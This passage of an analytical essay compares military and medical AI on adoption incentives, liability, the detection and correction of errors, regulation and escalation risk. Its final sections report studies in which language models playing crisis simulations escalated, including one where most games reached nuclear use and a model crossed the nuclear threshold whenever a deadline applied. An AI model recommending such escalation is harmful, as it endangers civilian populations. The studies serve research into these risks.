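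The evidence supports a narrower version of Sullivan's first premise. The number of Maven users doubled after the war with Iran began, and jamming pushed both sides in Ukraine towards autonomous guidance. War clearly speeds up some kinds of adoption. Peacetime rivalry has a weaker effect, and the Pentagon has still taken more than a decade over many of its weapons.

### Who pays for a failure

If a hospital's software leads a doctor to give the wrong dose, the patient has a medical record and knows which hospital to complain to. The patient may sue the hospital or the maker, an insurer may raise premiums, and a regulator may order a recall. Many patients never learn that software contributed to their injury, so hospitals and makers pay for only some failures, and compensation cannot undo a death. But the prospect of paying gives a hospital a reason to ask, before buying a product, how often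 it fails.

An army that bombs the wrong house abroad seldom has to pay compensation. Sullivan points out that secrecy rules and limits on government liability can block claims. Taxpayers usually pay when equipment doesn't work. GAO gives the example of the US Army's augmented-reality headset, which has not produced an operational capability after three attempts in eight years. Sullivan also cites the Pentagon's parallel contracts with four AI companies as a sign that it can afford failures no business would accept. This example is less convincing, because hiring several suppliers is a common way to guard against one of them failing.

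His cost argument can be put as a simple rule. An institution has a financial reason to adopt a system when

benefit to the institution > share of the harm it pays for × total harm.

Suppose a system would bring its user a benefit worth 10 and cause harm worth 15. A hospital that expects to bear 80 percent of the harm, or 12, turns the system down because its share exceeds the benefit. An army that expects to bear 10 percent, or 1.5, buys it, although the system does more harm than good overall. Fear of falling behind an enemy makes the army even more likely to buy, because it adds to the benefit the army sees. These numbers are invented, and the real shares would be very hard to measure.

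The share also varies with the kind of failure. An army suffers much of the harm itself when faulty software crashes its helicopter or kills its own soldiers. Sullivan gives the example of Brave1, a technology accelerator backed by the Ukrainian government. Its "Test in Ukraine" programme lets foreign firms try weapons in combat and receive performance data, and the head of Brave1 advertises that they don't have to wait months for permits. Sullivan is right that the firms put others at risk, since failures endanger Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. But Ukraine, which allows the tests, is risking its own people's lives, and those people are also in danger if better weapons arrive late.

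Civilian institutions also let harm fall on others. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used much simpler automation than AI, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for years before a legal challenge helped to end it. This counts against Sullivan's argument that governments' reluctance to let AI distribute civil benefits shows how careful institutions become when they bear the consequences themselves. Hospitals have a milder version of the same incentive with billing software, since they collect the extra revenue while patients and insurers pay for some of the errors. Hospital use of AI has also been growing fastest in billing.

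Hospital caution can also harm patients. A hospital that declines an accurate cancer-detection program will rarely have to compensate the patients whose tumours it misses as a result. Slower adoption can therefore leave patients to bear the harm from delay instead of the harm from error. Which is greater depends on the program.

### How lawful strikes add up

Sullivan's most original point about harm concerns attacks that go as planned. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sullivan stresses that lawyers apply this rule of proportionality to each strike separately, without adding up the deaths from a whole campaign. So each lawful target that AI finds gives an army another strike in which it may accept some civilian deaths.

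Suppose an army finds 100 lawful targets in a month and expects each strike to kill two civilians, which its lawyers judge proportionate every time. If the forecasts are right, it kills 200 civilians. If AI helps it find 1,000 lawful targets in a month and the same judgment holds for each, it kills 2,000 civilians without an unlawful strike. These additional deaths don't depend on software mistakes, so identifying targets more accurately would not prevent them.

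Defenders of AI can reply that better information also reduces the harm from each strike. Software might show that a family leaves the building every morning, or that a smaller bomb would be enough. Since total deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike, the reduction needed to keep the total from rising is

1 − 1/k,

where k is the factor by which the number of strikes grows. If strikes double, harm per strike has to fall by half. If they increase tenfold, it has to fall by 90 percent, in this case from two deaths per strike to 0.2. Halving the harm per strike would be a real achievement, but the army would still kill 1,000 civilians instead of 200.

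There are good reasons to expect the total to rise less than tenfold. Armies tend to attack the most valuable targets first, and if the thousandth is a minor supply hut, the law permits less civilian harm in attacking it. Armies must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so an officer who learns that a family leaves every morning can't ignore it. Some states have declared that they judge the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", which can cover several linked strikes but doesn't set a limit for a campaign. And if the army would eventually have found the same 1,000 targets without AI, then AI makes the deaths happen sooner but doesn't add to them.

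Faster attacks could save lives by ending a war early. But if an army carried out ten times as many strikes per month, with the same harm per strike, the war would have to last a tenth as long for total harm to stay the same. Fast targeting did not end the 2026 war with Iran, so that war gives little reason to expect such a reduction. Sullivan's calculation is best read as a warning about what the law allows, because actual deaths depend on how many extra targets an army attacks and how much care it takes.

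Medicine has a similar problem. If a hospital system screens ten times as many healthy people for cancer with the same test, about ten times as many will have false alarms, and some will undergo needless biopsies. Before recommending a screening programme, experts estimate these harms for the whole population and compare them with the lives saved. Armed forces could make a similar estimate before expanding a list of targets, but on Sullivan's reading the rule of proportionality does not require one.

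### Comparing systems instead of fields

Wood and colleagues would object to comparing "military AI" with "medical AI" as wholes, because they hold that risks belong to particular systems and uses. They accept that lawmakers may need a broad word such as "AI" to define what a law covers, but think it is unhelpful when discussing a specific system. For that, they recommend naming the technology, the task, the step in the work where people use it, and who controls it. "Image-recognition software that proposes buildings as targets, which an officer must approve" would meet that standard.

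They say that software that proposes targets may lead to attacks on the wrong people, while office software may erode people's skills and make them think less critically. For predictive maintenance, they list technical problems such as unreliability but no ethical or legal ones. This seems too generous, since a missed crack in a rotor can kill a helicopter crew.

The type of AI explains the adoption figures better than whether its users are soldiers or doctors. Office software spread fast in both fields, while AI that depends on a new weapon can take many years. Narayanan and Kapoor explain better than Sullivan why 1.7 million people can try a chatbot before their department has worked out how to reorganise work around it. Sullivan's argument is strongest for software that proposes targets in wartime, when the pressure to act is greatest and the people harmed by mistakes have the least power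 over those who make them.

Wood and colleagues cannot fully explain why the same system may be safer in one institution than in another, because they deliberately set aside most questions of context. They acknowledge that context usually matters more than the system in deciding whether a use is permissible. Sullivan's argument is about that context, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. A fair comparison has to specify the system, the institution that uses it, and who suffers from its errors.

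The American company Clearview AI, for example, offered its facial recognition software to Ukraine, where Wood and colleagues think the likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. If the software matches a body to the wrong name, a family may be wrongly told that a relative has died, though the relative may later call home. At a checkpoint, a wrong match could lead soldiers to detain a civilian who cannot prove the mistake. A hospital that used such software to find patients' records could give someone the wrong treatment, but its staff could first ask most patients for their name and date of birth.

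## How errors are found and corrected in war and in medicine

A hospital or an army can correct an AI system's mistakes only if someone discovers them. Mistakes are easier to discover when people can later find out what the correct answer was, the system works in conditions like those in its training data, no opponent is trying to fool it, and outsiders can check the results. Medicine meets all four conditions better than war does, but its record of finding and correcting errors is uneven.

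### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate program raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. The following example uses invented numbers. A hospital program screens 100,000 people, 0.6 percent of whom are ill. It flags 90 percent of those who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 97 percent of those who are healthy (its specificity). A targeting program rates 1,000,000 people in a war zone, 1 percent of whom are combatants. It has the same sensitivity and a higher specificity of 99 percent.

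| Invented example | Screening | Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ill people or combatants | 600 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 540 | 9,000 |
| Missed | 60 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,982 | 9,900 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 48% |

The positive predictive value is the number of correct flags divided by all flags. For targeting, it is 9,000 ÷ 18,900, or about 48 percent. Most flags are wrong in both medical screening and targeting because healthy people and civilians are so numerous. In the targeting case, the 1 percent of civilians flagged by mistake (9,900 people) outnumber the 90 percent of combatants flagged correctly (9,000).

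By this measure the targeting program is three times as good, but its mistakes are far more dangerous because a civilian whom the army flags may die. A healthy person whom the hospital flags usually goes home after another scan or a biopsy, though these can be frightening and painful.

The hospital's advantage is its second test. Suppose this test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent and its errors are unrelated to the first test's. It would confirm 513 of the 540 who are ill and clear all but about 149 of the 2,982 healthy people, raising the positive predictive value to 77 percent. An equally accurate second check would leave 8,550 combatants and 495 civilians on the army's list, but the army would need new evidence for it, such as several days of watching a house. An officer who rechecks the phone records the program used will repeat many of its errors, even without automation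 bias.

All this can be missed if only an accuracy figure is reported. The hypothetical targeting program classifies 98.9 percent of people correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 99 percent. The best-known military figure, the 90 percent that Israeli officers gave for Lavender, is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the army checked only people whom Lavender had flagged, 90 percent is the share of flags that were correct, known as the positive predictive value. If the sample also included people it had not flagged, that share could be much lower.

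### Learning the truth afterwards

In breast screening, doctors eventually discover most false alarms and missed tumours. A biopsy can show that a suspicious result was a false alarm. A missed tumour often turns up as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. The count of misses is still incomplete, since some slow tumours never cause symptoms.

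Armies learn much less about their errors. Sullivan argues that in most operations the ground truth is incomplete at best, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A strike can destroy the phone or papers that would identify the victim, and relatives may be afraid to talk to the army that killed him. Nobody counts the fighters whom the program failed to flag. Commanders also have reasons to record a doubtful strike as a success. If an army lists every man it kills as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise, its records will make the program look accurate. If developers then train the next version on those records, it will repeat the same mistakes.

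The finding that misidentification caused about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 doesn't provide an error rate, because it doesn't account for the total number of strikes. Misidentification could cause 50 of 100 incidents whether the army carried out 1,000 strikes or 100,000. The figure also leaves out incidents the military never recognised.

### A trial with 100,000 women

The best evidence on a medical AI system comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read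 it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers then counted the interval cancers that appeared. They had decided in advance to accept the AI method if its rate was no more than 20 percent higher than the standard method's. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since the top of that range is below 1.20, the AI method passed. But the range includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

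ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) went further, making a causal claim from counts that Gommers and colleagues reported only descriptively. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). The article also cites two earlier results from the trial that are better supported, a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading work and a 29 percent rise in the number of cancers they detected.

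Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Finding tumours that would never have caused harm can also raise sensitivity. That is less of a worry here because the gain appeared for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, but the published results do not establish that fewer women will die.

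In MASAI, pairs of Swedish radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers that the trial could count. No armed force is known to have published a similar figure for its targeting staff, with or without software. MASAI's results may not hold in every hospital, because other countries have different scanners and patients. In November, England began a £10 million trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

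### Approval and recalls

Few medical AI products have evidence of this quality. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and only three of those trials mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. It found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed studies that independent researchers ran later. But even if ten times as many devices had a trial, about three-quarters would still have none.

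The approval rules explain much of this. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the FDA sorts devices into low, moderate and high risk. Makers of high-risk devices generally have to supply clinical evidence. Most AI devices count as moderate risk and go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This does not require a prospective test on patients. A company can therefore compare its device to an older one that was itself compared to a still older one, without any of the makers having run a trial.

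After approval, makers must report adverse events, and they generally need new permission for significant changes unless the FDA has agreed to a plan for those changes in advance. Such plans matter for AI because developers expect to keep updating it. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform once hospitals are using them.

Some AI medical devices are recalled soon after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and 43 percent of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall.

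That link may be weaker than it looks. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a similar list of 903 devices and found a recall rate of 2.6 percent for those with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent for those without. But the recall rate was also higher for products that combine software with hardware, at 12.1 percent, than for software alone, at 2.1 percent. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with missing study information still seemed riskier, but the estimate was very uncertain. Problems with how people used a device were about as common among the recalled products as software faults, so testing the software alone would not have caught every problem.

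A recall is a sign of failure, but also of a system for detecting failures and requiring someone to respond. The response can be slow. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The nearest military equivalent would be the register of weapon failures and near misses in the US Senate committee's draft defence bill.

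The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that more than half of US hospitals had installed, is an older example of a failure that outsiders caught. Researchers reported in 2021 that it had missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. If 7 in every 100 patients have sepsis, such a program raises 18 alerts and catches two or three of the 7, so about seven alerts in eight are false. The researchers could measure these errors because medical records later showed who had developed sepsis, and they could publish the result without asking the company that sold the model.

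### Unfamiliar conditions and enemies who adapt

Developers in both fields have trouble when conditions differ from those in the training data. Treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology matched doctors' decisions in only 33 percent of cancer cases in Denmark and, for stomach cancer, 12 percent in China, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. Treatment guidelines vary between countries, so these differences don't prove that Watson was wrong, but they do mean that a hospital cannot assume a product will suit its patients. Published studies often don't show whether it will. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical studies for 13 of 43 recalled devices. Only one gave results by sex and two by age.

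The few public figures on Maven suggest a similar weakness. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. Maven has had more than two years to improve, so its scores may be far too low for today's version. The drop in snow is still a reason to test a system in the climate where it will be used.

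A change in the population can make the program perform as badly as a change in the weather can. Suppose the army in the invented example moves its program to a region where only 0.1 percent of people are combatants. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the program now flags 900 combatants and 9,990 civilians, and the positive predictive value falls from 48 to 8 percent. The officers may not notice, because the screen looks the same and the list is still long.

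Combatants learn to avoid detection, whereas hospitals rarely face anybody who wants a diagnosis to be wrong, although hackers do attack them and US law requires makers of connected devices to plan for this. If half of the combatants whom the invented program used to flag start leaving their phones at home, it flags 4,500 combatants instead of 9,000 but as many civilians as before, so its positive predictive value falls to 31 percent. If they also give their old phones to neighbours, it falls further. A test result from last year can therefore be badly out of date even if nobody has changed the software.

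Opponents can also attack the system itself. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warns that armed forces often build on commercial models, and that weak points in the supply chain could let outsiders alter the data or the model. Hospitals that buy commercial models run the same risk, but they have fewer enemies with a state's resources.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

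On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot, which used rules written by engineers rather than machine learning, had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators concluded that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

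The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and only nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If every flight had passed a Patriot battery and the system had mistaken just one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. An operator who trusted its missile alarms would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

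Investigators could establish the facts because the victims were on their own side. Commanders knew who had been flying, and two governments wanted an explanation. When an army kills a stranger on a road abroad, it usually has no record of who was travelling and is under less pressure to investigate.

### Who is allowed to check

Both medicine and war involve secrecy. Medical companies often withhold their data, and the FDA does some of its monitoring in private. But independent doctors can test a product on their own patients, and a patient who sues can sometimes force a company to hand over documents. The AI Now Institute points out that military AI is subject to both the developer's commercial secrecy and the army's classification. Sullivan adds that the American government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and that the Pentagon's AI strategy has classified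 annexes.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who read that a vision model fails in snow would move tanks when it snowed. That is a reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from independent inspectors. Armed forces can give inspectors security clearances, or publish results once a system is out of use.

European law treats the two fields very differently. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these requirements until December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Medical devices are in the later group, and lawmakers are still working out how the Act should fit with existing device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).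 Systems already on sale before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

None of this covers systems that people use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the Act. *Recital 24*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion on the grounds that national security is a matter for the member states and that international law already governs defence. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one program to both armies and hospitals must still follow the Act when it sells to hospitals. Governments may apply similar tests to their weapons voluntarily, but nobody can use the Act to make them do it.

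### The Pentagon's own testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation works inside US military secrecy, checking whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It is independent of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and said that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

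GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the office before the order, 30 the month after it and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), an article about the same audit, puts the starting figure at 126. By January 2026, the office had lost about half its civilian posts on the first count and nearly two-thirds on the second. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing or ended.

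The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge whether a drone can cope with jamming. As of February, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route, and some staff feared that the services would use that route to avoid tests. New units for cyber and space, however, regained staff faster than most of the others.

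GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, since an office with fewer testers is less likely to find one. Hegseth has defended the trade-off, saying that he intends to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. His argument works if the new weapon is better than the one it replaces, which testers are supposed to check.

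### The reply from the armed forces

Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, thinks critics underestimate how much weapons are checked. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, he writes that lawyers review a weapon throughout its life, engineers test it in simulations, trials and exercises, and AI is not exempt. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior reviews for autonomous weapons. On paper, the military process can be stricter than the medical one. Armed forces have certified missiles, explosives and nuclear weapons for decades, while many medical AI products reach hospitals without a trial on patients.

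However, Shanahan describes procedures without saying how often they catch a faulty system, and he wrote before the cuts to the testing office. He accepts that AI brings new risks, such as systems that keep learning after they are tested. He says he could find no formal risk framework for military AI anywhere, and he proposes one with five levels. The highest level covers systems that most states would consider too dangerous to use, such as AI that replaces human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. The other levels, in descending order, are high-risk weapons, medium-risk weapons, decision support with a direct link to combat, and office systems. He would tolerate somewhat more risk in decision support than in weapons, which is hard to defend if officers spend only seconds on each recommendation.

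Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, agree that the armed forces have demanding safety standards. They cite MIL-STD-882, which requires the Pentagon's engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest to an acceptable level. But they object that AI companies and their supporters are using America's race with China to justify replacing such standards with looser ones. They therefore disagree with Shanahan about whether armed forces still apply the old rules to new AI, and outsiders can't settle this without seeing test results.

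Defenders of military AI also point out that nobody can say software makes things worse, because human error in war is poorly measured. For the same reason, nobody can say that it makes things better. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

Their objection is a sound warning against relying on averages, since a program can repeat one mistake thousands of times, but it goes too far if it rules out the comparison altogether. When software advises a person, the realistic alternative is a person working without it, and MASAI was informative because it compared the two. A sensible standard would require a fair comparison with people and a limit on harm. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed such a limit for nuclear power, at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments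 have not agreed on an equivalent for AI. To set one for targeting software, they would first need a reliable count of the people it has led armies to kill by mistake.

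## Whether military AI makes escalation more likely

The main reason to think military AI carries a danger with no real counterpart in medicine is that an army may learn of a program's mistake only when the enemy shoots back, while a hospital may have weeks to find and correct one.

A conflict escalates when it grows in scale or violence. Escalation is deliberate if a government knowingly widens the conflict. It is inadvertent if the government intends the act but does not expect it to escalate the conflict. For example, a navy might hunt submarines only to protect its convoys, while the enemy concludes that it is targeting the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Escalation is accidental if nobody in charge intended the act, as when a faulty program fires a missile.

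CSET's summary of *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* links accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation to different failures of AI. Attacks that use AI or interfere with it could cause accidental escalation by setting off unforeseen technical failures. Insecure or badly trained AI could mislead decision makers into escalating inadvertently. A government might escalate deliberately if it discovered that an enemy had compromised its AI and feared that its most important weapons would no longer survive an attack. One hacked program could lead to all three, so the categories depend on what people intend and expect rather than on the type of software.

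### Less time to decide

One argument is that AI speeds up attacks, which gives leaders less time to respond and makes them more likely to strike or to let a machine decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that, for this reason, states might delegate even the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI.

AI speeds up targeting, but a long-range missile still takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A government can also take a day to find out what happened before responding to a fast attack if it is sure some of its weapons would survive, but not if it fears losing them all in the first hour.

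The claim that haste is dangerous has better support. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, but Kennedy settled on a naval blockade during the nearly one week they had before the crisis became public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites a warning that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in that crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

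### Errors that look like intentions

An AI error can start a fight if a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, or if a weapon hits something its owner didn't mean to attack.

The best-known false warning came just after midnight on September 26, 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches when a siren sounded and "Launch" appeared on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). He reported a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Such an error can start a war only if somebody believes the machine and acts before anyone can check. Petrov didn't believe it, but the experiments on automation bias are a reason not to rely on the next officer being as sceptical.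 Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a related worry from a RAND workshop, that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed false information.

If a software bug makes a weapon attack by mistake, the enemy sees the attack but can't see the bug that caused it. An apology may not help, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame its software. Escalation also depends on who the victims are. Patriot batteries shot down British and American jets in 2003 without starting a new conflict, because everyone involved was on the same side.

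### Machines that react to each other

Some analysts fear that the automated forces of two countries could respond to each other faster than any officer could follow. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the popular name for this, "flash wars". A flash war can happen only if both sides have allowed their systems to shoot, each system treats the other's response as a new threat, and nobody can interrupt in time.

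In a 2020 RAND war game about automated forces, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals people use to deter each other, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain who turns his ship away slowly may want the other side to notice that he is backing off, but a program that tracks only distance and speed could miss this. One war game is not enough to estimate how likely inadvertent escalation is.

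Permission to shoot is the easiest of the three conditions for armed forces to control. For example, two ships whose automatic guns shoot only at incoming missiles cannot trigger each other's guns. That risk arises when a system is also allowed to fire at whatever launched the missile.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons will make war more common even if they work well. The deaths of a country's own soldiers make war unpopular at home. If machines replace those soldiers, fewer die, so leaders face less opposition to starting a war. Between great powers, this makes small clashes more likely, and some could grow. Weaker countries that cannot inflict losses on an army of machines may turn to terrorism instead.

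Simmons-Edler and colleagues strengthen their argument by assuming that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Better software would therefore not solve the problem, and might make it worse by letting machines replace more soldiers. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that states keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, accepting more deaths among soldiers in each war in the hope of having fewer wars.

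The argument that military AI makes escalation more likely by putting fewer soldiers at risk depends on how much military deaths restrain leaders compared with cost, public opinion abroad and fear of retaliation. It is strongest for attacks on countries that can't hit back. A government that attacks a nuclear power puts its own cities at risk, however few soldiers it sends.

### Fear of losing the power to retaliate

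Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. If AI helped an enemy find a country's missile trucks and submarines, the enemy might hope to destroy them all at once. Participants in a RAND workshop that Defense One covered worried that smarter analysis and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are exposed has the same reasons to build more, keep them on high alert or use them early as one whose missiles really are exposed.

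Fear of a first strike can lead a state to put more autonomy into its nuclear weapons. RAND's 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war gives the example of Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone. It would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, evade defences by itself and strike the American coast, presumably after an American attack had destroyed the Kremlin. The drone needs some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult.

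*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning countries' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries with large forces and hard-to-find submarines are less exposed than those with small arsenals. If an attacker could destroy 90 percent of a country's missiles, a country with 400 would have 40 left, but one with 20 would have two.

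### Crisis games with language models

No government has let a language model run a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have tested models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which copies of one model governed eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations. All five escalated at first, and sometimes a run's escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. In the peaceful starting situation, 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, did so in about 7 percent of its actions. These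 models are long obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Unlike that study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used human players, 214 national security experts divided into 48 teams. In the game, the teams advised the American president in a crisis near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. Three GPT models played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team.

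GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Only some of the differences pointed towards war. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", so a staff that used such a model to imagine how different advisers would react would have learned very little.

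*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Across 21 games and 329 turns, 95 percent of the games reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. After nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender.

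GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold every time and won 75 percent of them. An official who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

The games also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme, and only the player who made it knew that the change was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's move more extreme than the one it had chosen. These cases illustrate how dangerous an accident is when two sides are already close to all-out nuclear war.

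*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with real countries filled in, and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of these answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

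The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint. Models picked a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. The study had no correct answers or human players to compare with, so it cannot show whether the models threatened too often.

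### What prompts, scores and stakes do to the results

Rates of nuclear use differ enormously across these experiments, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers set them up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), one of the studies in the table, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent was defenceless. The prompt presented the scenario as an academic game.

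| Experiment | The models' task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Govern eight countries for 14 days | 0 to 0.21% of actions, or about 7% without safety training |
| Payne | Win a nuclear crisis | 95% of games |
| Touchent | Win a game in which launching always wins | 0 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

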